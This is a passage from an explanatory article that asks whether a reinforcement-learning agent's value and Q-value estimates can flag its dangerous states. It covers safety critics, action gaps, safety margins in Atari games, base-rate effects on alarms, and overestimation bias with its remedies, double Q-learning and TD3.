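# Can an agent's own value estimates flag its most dangerous states?

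## Value functions, dangerous states and how an alarm is scored

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number, such as +1 when a robot arm puts an object in its place or −100 when a walking robot steps off a ledge. Almost all such agents also learn to estimate how much reward they will still collect. A sharp fall in that estimate ought to mean trouble, so a natural idea is to have it trigger an alarm that halts the agent or calls a person.

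An alarm based on the agent's own value estimates needs no extra sensor, because the estimates already exist, and it takes little enough computation to run at every step. *ValueFormer* (2026) describes a robot's value model that can raise an alert from each video frame while the robot works. Such an alarm could also reduce how much a human supervisor has to watch. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) computed safety margins for an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider. The margin is the number of random actions the agent could probably take before its expected loss passed a set limit. The 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses, so a supervisor who watched only those moments might prevent almost half of the losses.

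An agent learns its value estimates from experience, and a competent agent has little experience of disaster. Its estimates might flag dangerous states, or they might be least accurate in those states.

### From rewards to values

At each time step the agent is in a state *s*, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s′*. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually discounted. Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a loss of 100 ten steps away counts as only about 35 now. This keeps the sum finite, but it also gives distant dangers less weight.

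The value function V(s) is the expected return from state *s* when the agent follows a given policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action *a* and follows the policy from then on. The learned model that estimates either of them, usually a neural network, is the critic. The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

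V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here E is the average over what the policy may do and how the environment may respond. The equation for Q has the same form, with Q(s′,a′) in place of V(s′).

An agent could learn V by waiting for each episode to end and averaging the returns it got. Most methods instead update V(s) without waiting, by moving it a little towards the target r + γV(s′). Using the critic's own estimate for the next state in the target is called bootstrapping. Suppose a critic assigns a value of 5.0 to a path beside a drop. The robot takes one step, receives a reward of 1 and arrives at a spot with an estimated value of 2.0. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8, which is 2.2 below the current estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, from 5.0 to 4.78.

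If the spot is really a crumbling ledge with a true value of −10, the target should have been −8 and the estimate should have dropped to 3.7. The critic's error about the ledge also distorts its estimate for the path leading there.

Optimistic errors, which make a state look better than it is, are the most harmful kind for an alarm. They come mainly from taking the best of several noisy estimates, rarely visiting dangerous states, and extrapolating to states and actions that the data never covered.

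### Reward critics and failure critics

In a critic trained on task reward, danger is only one ingredient. A low V may mean that the robot is about to fall, or merely that it is far from its goal. Researchers therefore often train a separate critic on failures alone. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, gave theirs its own Bellman equation, in which I(s) is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 if it is not:

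Q_safe(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[ Q_safe(s′,a′) ]

A safety critic gives a score of 1 to a state that is already a failure, and gives any other state the discounted risk of the states that follow it. Other papers call it a cost critic or hazard critic, and "failure critic" covers all of these. Because of the discount, the score is not quite a probability. With γ_safe = 0.9, a certain failure ten steps away scores 0.35.

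Removing the discount can make a critic overestimate danger. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) trained an undiscounted critic on failures alone for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It classed every test state as dangerous, including the 23.6% that were safe. The only fixed target in its training was the value for failure. Every other target was the critic's own estimate for the next state, so nothing pulled the estimates back towards safety. The method they propose adds a goal. The target is 0 if the robot has failed, 1 if it has reached the goal, and the estimate for the next state otherwise. V is then the probability of reaching the goal before failing.

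### Three meanings of "dangerous"

Papers on this subject use "dangerous" for at least three different properties of a state, and they do not always say which.

The most common is *likely failure*, meaning that the agent will probably fail if it carries on as it usually does. Fontanari and colleagues measure this for robots by estimating the probability of success. For language-model agents, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) similarly defines value as the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes from a given step with its remaining budget. Both probabilities depend on the agent's policy, so a different agent in the same state could have a different one.

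A *dead-end* is a state from which failure is certain whatever the agent does next. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for such states among intensive-care patients with sepsis. They set a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, used no discount, and assumed the best available treatment at every later step. The exact Q-value of a treatment, with its sign reversed, is then the minimum probability of death after that treatment, and the value of a state is exactly −1 if and only if the state is a dead-end. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) formally distinguishes states where failure is certain under one policy from states where it is certain under every policy.

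A state can also be dangerous because one wrong action would do serious damage, even if all is going well. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) calls a state critical when its Q-values vary greatly across actions, with a few good choices and many mediocre or bad ones. The action gap is the difference in Q-value between the best action and another action. Grushin and colleagues measure the stakes directly by replacing the agent's choices with random ones for a number of steps and recording the expected drop in reward. In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away but can lose the point when the ball is close to the paddle.

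An invented robot with two actions, left and right, shows how the three come apart.

| State | Chance of a fall after left / right | How often the agent goes left | Failure likely? | Dead-end? | Mistake costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bridge, practised agent | 0 / 1 | 99% | No (1%) | No | Yes |
| Same bridge, novice agent | 0 / 1 | 10% | Yes (90%) | No | Yes |
| Already over the edge | 1 / 1 | Any | Yes | Yes | No |

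An alarm based on the spread of Q-values would sound on the bridge but stop in mid-air, where both actions are equally hopeless. An alarm for likely failure would not distinguish the novice on the bridge from the robot in free fall, although a better driver could still take over from the novice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) identifies a related confusion in an earlier method, whose failure critic followed the agent's task policy and could class safe states as dead-ends where the agent had explored little. An alarm that sounds only at true dead-ends is, by definition, too late for the agent to avoid failure.

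### Missed dangers, false alarms and lead time

An alarm uses a threshold to turn an estimate into a yes or a no. It can miss a danger by staying off in a dangerous state, or raise a false alarm by going on in a safe one. Either error can appear in a paper as a "false positive", depending on whether "positive" there means danger or safety. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. Fatemi and colleagues used a strict threshold for "red" flags and a looser one for "yellow" flags, which were meant to catch deterioration earlier, though with more false alarms. They also note that critics tend to overestimate values, which reduces false alarms and increases missed dangers.

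Counting either error requires knowing which states are truly dangerous, which takes a lot of computation. Fontanari and colleagues ran their simulator 4,000 times from each test state. They counted a state as safe only if the whole 99.5% confidence interval for its success rate lay at or above 0.99, and as unsafe only if the whole interval lay below 0.99. They left out the few states whose intervals included values on both sides of that threshold. Much earlier work had no such reference. Grushin and colleagues complain that tests of criticality measures counted false alarms, where the reading was high at a harmless moment, but tended to ignore missed dangers, where it was low at a dangerous one.

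A failure critic can also be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of the states it rates at a 20% chance of failure, for example, a fifth end in failure. Calibration is useful, but it is a weak requirement. If one state in 1,000 leads to failure, a critic that outputs 0.1% for every state is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless as an alarm because it gives dangerous and safe states the same score.

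Lead time is how long before the failure the alarm sounds. Fatemi and colleagues report that their method identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead-end up to 48 hours before the recorded death, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robots, scores timing as the fraction of the run that has passed at the first alarm, and counts a missed failure as 1. It also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs with no false alarm, and a combined score that rewards early detection. *CURA* (2026), an external monitor for agents that operate computers, does not use a value function. It caught 42.3% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the end of the run, with false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs.

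In practice, an alarm's usefulness depends on how much time remains in which someone can still help. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by restarting simulated robots from saved points in failed runs to find the latest point at which an available response still had an estimated success rate of at least one half. In one setting, 14 of 66 failed runs had such a point if the robot could only carry on, and 34 had one if it could also try a scripted recovery. The useful lead time therefore depends on the available responses as well as the alarm.

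### Why good averages can hide a bad alarm

Researchers often report a critic's accuracy as an average over states. Take 10,000 states, of which 10 are dangerous. Suppose the critic is wrong by 1.0 on each dangerous state, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is as wrong as it can be, and by 0.01 on all the others. The root-mean-square error is

√[ (10 × 1.0² + 9,990 × 0.01²) / 10,000 ] ≈ 0.03

That score looks excellent, but the critic has misjudged every dangerous state. Another critic that was exactly right about those ten states and wrong by 0.04 on the rest would score 0.04 and rank lower, though it would make a much better alarm. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make the same point about medicine in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*: a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case, which the average over all patients does not show.

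The rarity of dangerous states also distorts the alarm's score. Suppose that 1 state in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm goes off in 90% of dangerous states and 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 states, it would go off in 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, would be correct. Catching every dangerous state would raise that to just 9%, whereas cutting false alarms to 0.1% of safe states would raise it to 47%.

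This is the base-rate effect, an old problem in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He argued that if the detector were much less accurate than that, the person on duty would learn to ignore it.

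The same arithmetic applies to detectors of failure in AI agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a detector whose flags were correct at least 97% of the time, on a test set where 87% of runs failed. At a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, a quarter of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% did.

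Whether such an alarm is worth having depends on the response it triggers. An alarm that is wrong eleven times in twelve may be tolerable if a check takes seconds and a missed danger could kill someone, but not if each alarm stops a robot and restarts its task. Under the cost model of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, even an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately could raise false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before the needless restarts outweighed the savings from stopping failed runs early.

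### Two kinds of uncertainty

A critic can also be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in outcomes caused by chance in the environment, and it remains however much data the critic has. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data removes it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of each. Nobody can do better than even odds when predicting the toss of a fair coin, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would resolve it.

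A failure critic can give the same estimate of 50% for a wet floor where the robot slips half the time, however often it has crossed, and for a new floor where it has never been. More crossings would confirm the estimate for the wet floor but might completely overturn the one for the new floor, and the estimate alone does not show which floor the robot is on.

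## Reading danger from the values an agent already has

An alarm could use four numbers from an ordinary reward critic. Two come from V, and two come from comparing the Q-values of the available actions.

| Signal | Formula | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | V(s) below a threshold | Likely failure under the current policy |
| Falling value | V(s) − V(s′) | The step at which failure became likelier |
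| Action gap | Highest Q(s,a) minus the average or the lowest Q(s,a) | A costly mistake |
| Variance of Q | Varₐ[Q(s,a)] | A costly mistake |

As the example of the robot on the bridge showed, none of them picks out dead-ends.

### Low values

Board-game programs that train by playing against themselves have long resigned once their value estimate falls below a threshold, which saves the computing time of finishing lost games. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) played 10% of games to the end regardless, and used them to set a threshold with a false-alarm rate below 5%. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) plays out 20% of games. It accepts a threshold only after at least 100 would-be resignations, and only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the share that ended in a draw or a win is at most 2.5%. The measured rate still exceeded that target at times, and the threshold needs continual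 adjustment because the value estimates shift during training.

Low values are well suited to flagging dangerous states in chess or Go because the reward depends only on who won, so V is an estimate of the result. That estimate can still be wrong. The Go program KataGo has rated positions as almost certainly won shortly before losing them.

Robots are harder. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, found a plain threshold on value unreliable because a robot arm often passes through low-value states while it touches, aligns or regrasps an object, and most of these need no help. They score the recent trend instead:

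R_t = (1 − V_t) · Σᵢ γᵣⁱ [ ε − (V_{t−i} − V_{t−i−1}) ]

V runs from 0 to 1, ε is the progress expected at each step, and the sum covers the last K steps, with γᵣ giving older steps less weight. Without that weighting, the sum is Kε − (V_t − V_{t−K}), the progress expected over the window minus the progress made. With K = 10 and ε = 0.02, a robot whose value stays at 0.5 has a sum of 0.2 and a score of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A dip that the robot makes up within the window does not change this sum, though a deep one still raises the score while it lasts. On five real tasks, average success rose from 81% to 88%, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. These gains depend on both the alarm and a learned recovery policy that takes over after it.

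A low value can also mean that little reward is left to collect. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified 2D version of Minecraft. The game gives 1 point the first time the agent completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. It also adds 0.1 for each unit of health gained and deducts 0.1 for each unit lost. In a typical successful episode, the agent completed nearly every achievement within a few hundred steps. The critic's value estimate started high and fell almost to zero over those steps, so an alarm for low values would have sounded for most of the episode.

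The agent has no memory, so the critic seems to judge progress from the inventory. To test this, Naderi and colleagues took an early and a late scene from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped only the inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes. The critic had also learned a good deal about danger. In 82% of the states tested, the sight of water added more to its estimate when health and water were both low than when either was full.

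Yet 69% of the episodes ended with the agent walking into lava. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas an agent that runs out of food or water loses 0.1 reward for each unit of health it loses before dying. The critic's estimate was negative in 71.8% of the states just before the lava. The value after an episode ends is zero, so by the critic's estimates, entering the lava from those states was better than continuing. A threshold at zero would have flagged those states and missed the rest. The number of false alarms would depend on how many harmless states also have negative estimates, and late estimates in this game are close to zero. A critic trained on reward can flag only outcomes that the reward penalizes. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, it stopped walking into lava and completed the two hardest achievements more often.

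### Falling values

A fall in value is useful because it points to a particular step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* uses such falls to find where a language-model agent went wrong. It estimates the chance of success before and after a step, then tests whether the difference is statistically significant. If the chance does not drop when a software test fails, the failure is probably a symptom of an earlier problem.

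With a reward critic, a fall in V has the same flaw as a low V. Collecting a reward uses it up, so V also falls after a success. Adding the reward corrects for this and gives r + γV(s′) − V(s), the difference between the bootstrapping target and the old estimate. If the critic is right, the Bellman equation makes this quantity zero on average, and a large negative reading means the step went worse than predicted. In Crafter, the point earned for an achievement would roughly cancel the fall in V. But a danger already included in the critic's estimate doesn't produce a negative reading either. A robot that starts on a path where it slips half the time would trigger no warning until it slipped.

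Learned critics may also fail to lower their estimates after a mistake. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several on recordings of a real robot arm in which the human operator made an error and then corrected it. One model, RECAP-Value, separated successful from failed runs perfectly, but it rated the start of the correction lower than the moments before the error in only 29.6% of cases. Another, Robometer, did so in 8.6%. Qin and colleagues attribute this to such models learning progress as a number that rises steadily through a successful run, so that their estimates keep rising through the mistake. Their own model, which also learned from marked corrections, reached 74.0%.

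### Gaps and variance between actions

Researchers first took an interest in the action gap as a way to prevent wrong choices, rather than as an alarm. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate is less likely to choose wrongly if that estimate is well above the others. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) therefore proposed training methods that widen the gap while leaving the best action unchanged. According to a theorem cited in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022), one of these methods, advantage learning, multiplies every gap by 1/(1 − α), where α is a setting of the method. Setting α to 0.9 makes every gap ten times as large. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) also notes that many different rewards lead to the same policy, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. A threshold that works for one agent may therefore be meaningless for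 another.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* used the gap to show people where a policy thinks its choices matter. It calls a state critical if

maxₐ Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s,a) > t

where |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold. It also tried a signal that needs no Q-values, low entropy, which means that the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. The Q-value version proved more reliable. In a study with 72 participants, people lost trust in a Pong-playing policy when they saw it take a wrong action in a critical state. They did not lose significantly more trust when a critical state was missing from the set they saw, so a person checking such a list may overlook a missed danger.

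More recent work instead treats high entropy as the sign of a critical state. *CARL* (2025) does this for language-model agents, on the grounds that they are more uncertain when a decision has large consequences. *DiVeR* (2026) similarly uses the spread among a robot policy's sampled actions. Both interpretations of entropy may be right for the agents they were applied to, because the 2018 study used policies trained to act as randomly as possible wherever the choice made little difference. A strong preference for one action was therefore a sign of high stakes. Without such training, a spread of candidate actions more plausibly reflects uncertainty about which one is right.

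Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, derived the variance signal from the return R. They took the total variance of the return from a state and subtracted the part that remains once the action is fixed:

Var[R | s] − Eₐ[ Var(R | s,a) ] = Varₐ[ Q(s,a) ]

The remaining variance comes from the choice of action, with all actions weighted equally. In a maze with a column of cliffs and one safe cell in the middle, this variance was highest in the safe cell. In the game Breakout, it was high when the paddle had to move to meet the ball and low once the paddle was certain to hit it.

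Variance can nevertheless rank states wrongly. Grushin and colleagues give an example with 21 actions. In one state, the policy's action earns 100 and the other twenty earn −100, so departing from the policy lowers the reward by 200, and the variance is about 1,814. In another state, the rewards are evenly spaced from −100 to 100. A random action there lowers the reward by 100 on average, half as much, but the variance is about 3,667. The gap between the best and the average reward is larger in the first state, so it ranks the two correctly.

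Both signals can also miss the critical moments of robots that rarely make large mistakes. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared several signals along a demonstration in which a robot arm picks up a hammer and drives in a nail. They judged the most critical phase to be just before the grasp, when the gripper lines up with the handle, because a slight misalignment can make the hammer fall. The variance of Q and the best-minus-average gap both peaked during contact instead. Each averages over every possible action, including those the robot would never take, and so needs accurate Q-values for all of them. Ciftci and colleagues propose a measure based only on small deviations from the demonstrated action, using the one that most raises the risk of failure. This measure peaked during the alignment, but it requires a separate critic that learns while an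 adversary disturbs the robot's actions, so it is not a by-product of the agent's ordinary training.

### From a gap to a safety margin

A gap of 3 tells a supervisor nothing until someone has worked out what a gap of 3 usually means for that agent. Grushin and colleagues do this with their direct measure of the stakes, the expected loss from n random actions before the agent returns to its policy. They call it *true criticality*:

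c(t, n) = E[return under the policy] − E[return with n random actions from time t]

They chose random actions over the worst available ones because the policy's ratings may not reflect its flaws, as Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) had explained in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. An action that the policy rates as the worst might be harmless.

Measuring true criticality means returning to a saved moment in the game and replaying it at least ten times, which is too slow for a live alarm. Collecting the data for two games and two kinds of agent took about a week on one desktop computer. A live alarm therefore needs a faster stand-in, the *proxy*. For agents trained with APE-X, a method that learns Q-values, the proxy is the highest Q-value minus the lowest. For agents trained with A3C, which learns action probabilities, it is the highest log-probability minus the lowest.

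To link the proxy to true criticality, they ran 1,000 episodes per agent and picked one moment from each. They chose half of these moments at random. Because the proxy is low most of the time, they chose the other half to cover its whole range. At each moment they recorded the proxy and the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. For each level of the proxy, they found the 95th percentile of true criticality, the loss that only one moment in twenty exceeds. The *safety margin* is the largest number of random actions for which this loss, and the loss for every smaller number they measured, stays within a limit the user sets.

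Suppose that when the proxy is 2, the 95th-percentile losses for 1, 2, 4 and 8 random actions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 points. A user who can accept a loss of 1 point has a margin of 4 actions, and a user who can accept only 0.5 has a margin of 2. While the agent runs, the system only computes the proxy and looks up the margin in a table.

The percentile also explains why dangers that the proxy misses shrink the margins. Suppose 100 moments have the same low proxy and 10 of them are dangerous. The 95th percentile falls among those 10, so all 100 moments get a small margin, which causes false alarms at the 90 safe ones. If only 3 of the 100 are dangerous, the percentile falls among the safe moments and the alarm still misses the 3 dangerous ones.

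### Results on Atari games

For moments left out of the calculation, the true loss stayed below the 95th percentile in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions.

Grushin and colleagues looked at the last few steps before the agent lost its ship in 100 episodes of Beamrider, to see whether small margins also predict failure. The margins below are for a tolerated loss of 1 point.

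| Agent (proxy) | Average margin | 4 steps before loss | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Losses with proxy in its top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C (log-probabilities) | 9.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 47% |
| APE-X (Q-values) | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 22% |

The much-quoted 47% is for the agent whose proxy comes from action probabilities. The gap between Q-values caught 22%, still over four times the 5% expected by chance. Both figures describe the proxy just before the loss. Four steps earlier, a fraction of a second in an Atari game, the APE-X agent's margin was almost the same as its average. An episode can also run to thousands of steps, so watching the most critical 5% could mean a hundred or more flagged moments for each loss. An automatic response might be fast enough, but a human supervisor could hardly intervene in time.

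In Pong, the A3C agent scored almost the maximum, yet its network seemed to underrate the importance of situations in the middle of the proxy's range. An agent can therefore play very well and still misjudge when its choices matter. A burst of random actions could disrupt the APE-X agent's play so badly that it lost a second point after the burst ended, and 16 random actions sometimes did more harm than 32.

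### When the policy itself is wrong

The action gap and true criticality both measure how much worse an agent would do if it departed from its policy. Both are high for a practised agent on a narrow bridge, even though it will almost certainly cross. That warning is useful to someone deciding when to let a novice take the controls, but it is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether the agent is about to fall.

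The opposite case, in which the policy itself is about to cause the failure, is worse. Random actions then do little harm and may even help, so true criticality is low just when the agent most needs to stop. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to the Beamrider losses, since the agent's own actions led to them. They argue that the proxy usually stays high anyway, because the agent has been in similar situations where it acted well and the choice mattered. If so, the proxy flags these cases only because it departs from true criticality. It would be better to measure criticality against an optimal policy than against the agent's own, but finding an optimal policy may be intractable.

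### Signals that change during training

The Q-values behind these signals change as the agent learns, and early on they are poor. For this reason, Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, had a human expert define in advance where in Pong the choice of action matters. They combined this with the agent's own uncertainty to decide when it should ask for advice. The agent learned faster, at least in the early stages.

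The signal can also fade later in training. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tracked the variance of Q in a maze with a gap between two cliffs so narrow that any step up or down meant a fall. They compared two schedules for reducing random exploration. Under a fixed schedule, the variance in the gap built up and then faded, while the agent kept collecting as much reward as before. Under an adaptive schedule, which cut exploration only when rewards improved, the variance persisted. They also tested four dangerous scenarios in a highway-driving simulator. The variance declined in all four under the fixed schedule and in only one under the adaptive schedule.

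The cause is less clear. Both groups of agents visited the gap about 6,000 times, so a lack of visits does not explain the difference. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that the adaptive schedule gave agents more usefully varied experience. But the agents that lost the signal had tried the fatal moves more often, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The researchers also caution that a high variance may reflect uncertainty in the estimates instead of real stakes. An agent can earn good rewards and still have lost the alarm signal during training, so the signal needs to be checked on the final agent.

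### Letting a classifier read the Q-values

Ordinary Q-values may hold more information about danger than their gap or variance captures. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) sorted each action's Q-value into a bucket and treated each combination of buckets as one abstract state. They then trained a classifier that used the abstract states visited so far in an episode to predict whether the episode would end in a safety violation.

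In 1,000 test episodes per task, the classifier predicted all 99 violations in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with an average warning of 105 steps and 11 false alarms. In Mountain-Car, where the agent drives a weak car out of a valley, it predicted all 132 violations, with an average warning of 74 steps and 2 false alarms. It did worse in highway driving, where it predicted 40 of 59 collisions, with about three steps' warning and 46 false alarms.

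This success depended on labelled failures, which the agent's own training does not supply. For each task, Zolfagharian and colleagues needed thousands of recorded episodes, more than 200 of them unsafe. Anyone with that many recorded failures could also train a failure critic directly.

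## Why choosing the best estimate makes risky actions look better

All the signals in the previous section depend on learned Q-values, which contain errors. When the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This is because a positive error makes an action more likely to be picked. Researchers call this maximization bias.

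### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose each estimate Q̂(a) is the true value Q(a) plus an error that is zero on average, and let a* be the action that is really best. The highest estimate can never be lower than the estimate for a*, which on average equals the true value of a*. Therefore

E[ maxₐ Q̂(a) ] ≥ E[ Q̂(a*) ] = maxₐ Q(a)

The size of the bias is easy to work out for *n* equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform between −e and e. On average, *n* random points divide an interval into n + 1 equal parts, so the largest error lies n/(n + 1) of the way from −e to e:

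bias = −e + 2e · n/(n + 1) = e(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With 9 actions and a largest possible error of e = 0.1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.1 × 8/10 = 0.08 on average, even though the estimate for each individual action is unbiased. With two actions, this bias would be 0.033.

Thrun and Schwartz published a version of this result in 1993. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proved that it holds even when the errors are not independent or random. If the errors for *n* equally good actions sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(n − 1)). For nine actions with the same mean square error as in the example, this minimum is 0.02.

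The bias disappears if one action is better than all the others by more than 2e, because errors then can't change which action is chosen. The bias is greatest when the actions are close in value.

Choosing the highest estimate also favours actions the agent knows little about. Suppose a robot can take a familiar path worth 1.0, which it estimates exactly, or an unfamiliar shortcut beside a drop, worth 0.9. The robot's estimate of the shortcut has an error uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The shortcut looks better whenever that error exceeds 0.1, which happens 40% of the time, and its estimate then averages 1.2. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.08, although neither path is worth more than 1.0. Whenever the robot takes the shortcut, its value estimate is above 1.0, so an alarm that triggers on low estimates stays off.

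### How bootstrapping spreads the error

Q-learning, a classic method for learning Q-values, uses the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), so an error in the highest estimate for one state enters the target for the state before it. With γ = 0.9, a bias of 0.08 raises the estimate by 0.072 one step earlier and by 0.028 ten steps earlier.

Now suppose every state along the way also offers nine equally good actions, each with its own noise. Each state then adds 0.08 to the discounted bias from the next state. The bias grows from 0.08 to 0.152 to 0.217 and approaches 0.08/(1 − 0.9) = 0.8, eight times the largest error the noise in any one state could cause. A state with a true value of −0.5 could have an estimate of 0.3, so an alarm that triggers below zero would miss it. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the bias approaches 8.

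If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions, and a designer could move the alarm's threshold to compensate. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in practice the errors differ between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads false information about which states are better. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) describes a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a bad action, the policy learns to take it, and the worse policy leads to worse estimates.

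van Hasselt and colleagues measured the bias in DQN, an agent that learns Atari games from the screen using a neural network for its Q-values. They compared its estimates with the returns it actually obtained. DQN overestimated in all 49 games they tested, though by very different amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores dropped as the overestimation set in. In Pong it played optimally despite slightly inflated values.

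### Where the noise is largest

When an estimate is an average of independent returns, its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of returns. A state with a hundredth of the data therefore has ten times the typical error, and ten times the bias, because the bias is proportional to that error. In the nine-action example, the bias would be 0.8 instead of 0.08. Competent agents rarely visit dangerous states, so the bias tends to be large there.

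Gaps in the data can have this effect even without randomness. van Hasselt and colleagues fitted one curve for each of ten equally good actions, using true values at a few states and leaving out different states for each action. The errors were larger where the samples were further apart, and the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere.

Scarce data does not always mean a larger bias, however. If nothing in the environment is random and the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action, a single visit can reveal the exact reward and next state. And if a network overrates every action in an unfamiliar state by the same amount, as it may when those actions are absent from its data, the estimates are wrong but choosing between them adds no further bias. Plentiful data may not help either. Some of the fitted curves were too simple to match the true values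 even at the sampled states, and an icy path that the robot has crossed many times can have noisier estimates than a dry one it has crossed twice.

An agent that is still learning can also correct its overestimates. If it takes an overrated action, the result is worse than expected and lowers the estimate. When the action is dangerous, the agent may have to cause an accident before it makes that correction.

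### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

The first widely used remedy was double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010. It separates the choice of an action from the scoring of that action:

1. Keep two sets of Q-values, Q₁ and Q₂, and assign each new experience at random to one of them.
2. To update Q₁, find the action that has the highest Q₁ in the next state.
3. Use Q₂'s estimate of that action in the target, which becomes r + γ Q₂(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q₁(s′,a′)).
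4. To update Q₂, swap the roles.

The method works because Q₂ learned from different data, so it is unlikely to share an error that makes an action look best in Q₁. With nine equally good actions and independent errors, the bias falls from 0.08 to zero. In the shortcut example, Q₁ still selects the shortcut 40% of the time, but Q₂ gives it an average value of 0.9. The target value therefore averages 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. This is less than the familiar path's value of 1.0, but it equals the average return of a robot that chooses by Q₁.

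Van Hasselt and colleagues applied the idea to DQN without training a second network. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network to stabilize its targets. In their version, Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the older copy estimates its value. The median score over 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. The value estimates also came much closer to the real returns.

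But an older copy of a network shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in every Atari game they tested except Montezuma's Revenge. Training two sets of Q-values that shared most of one network reduced overestimation in 42 of 57 games and improved the score in 47. Two fully separate networks reduced overestimation much further and often produced underestimates, but their overall score was 23% above Double DQN's, compared with 31% for the shared version. A designer who picks the version with the best score may therefore not get the most accurate critic, and accuracy matters more than score for an alarm.

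### The minimum of two critics

A robot that sets the force on each joint has infinitely many possible actions, so it cannot compare the Q-values of all of them. Instead, a second network, the actor, learns to output actions that get high Q-values from the first, the critic. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under some basic assumptions, this also leads to overestimation. They confirmed it on two simulated walking robots by comparing the estimates with average returns from 1,000 episodes.

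Scoring actions with an older copy of the critic hardly helped, because the policy changes slowly and the two copies were too similar. Two separately trained critics did better, but they still learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates, and some overestimation remained. The researchers' own method, TD3, takes the lower of two estimates:

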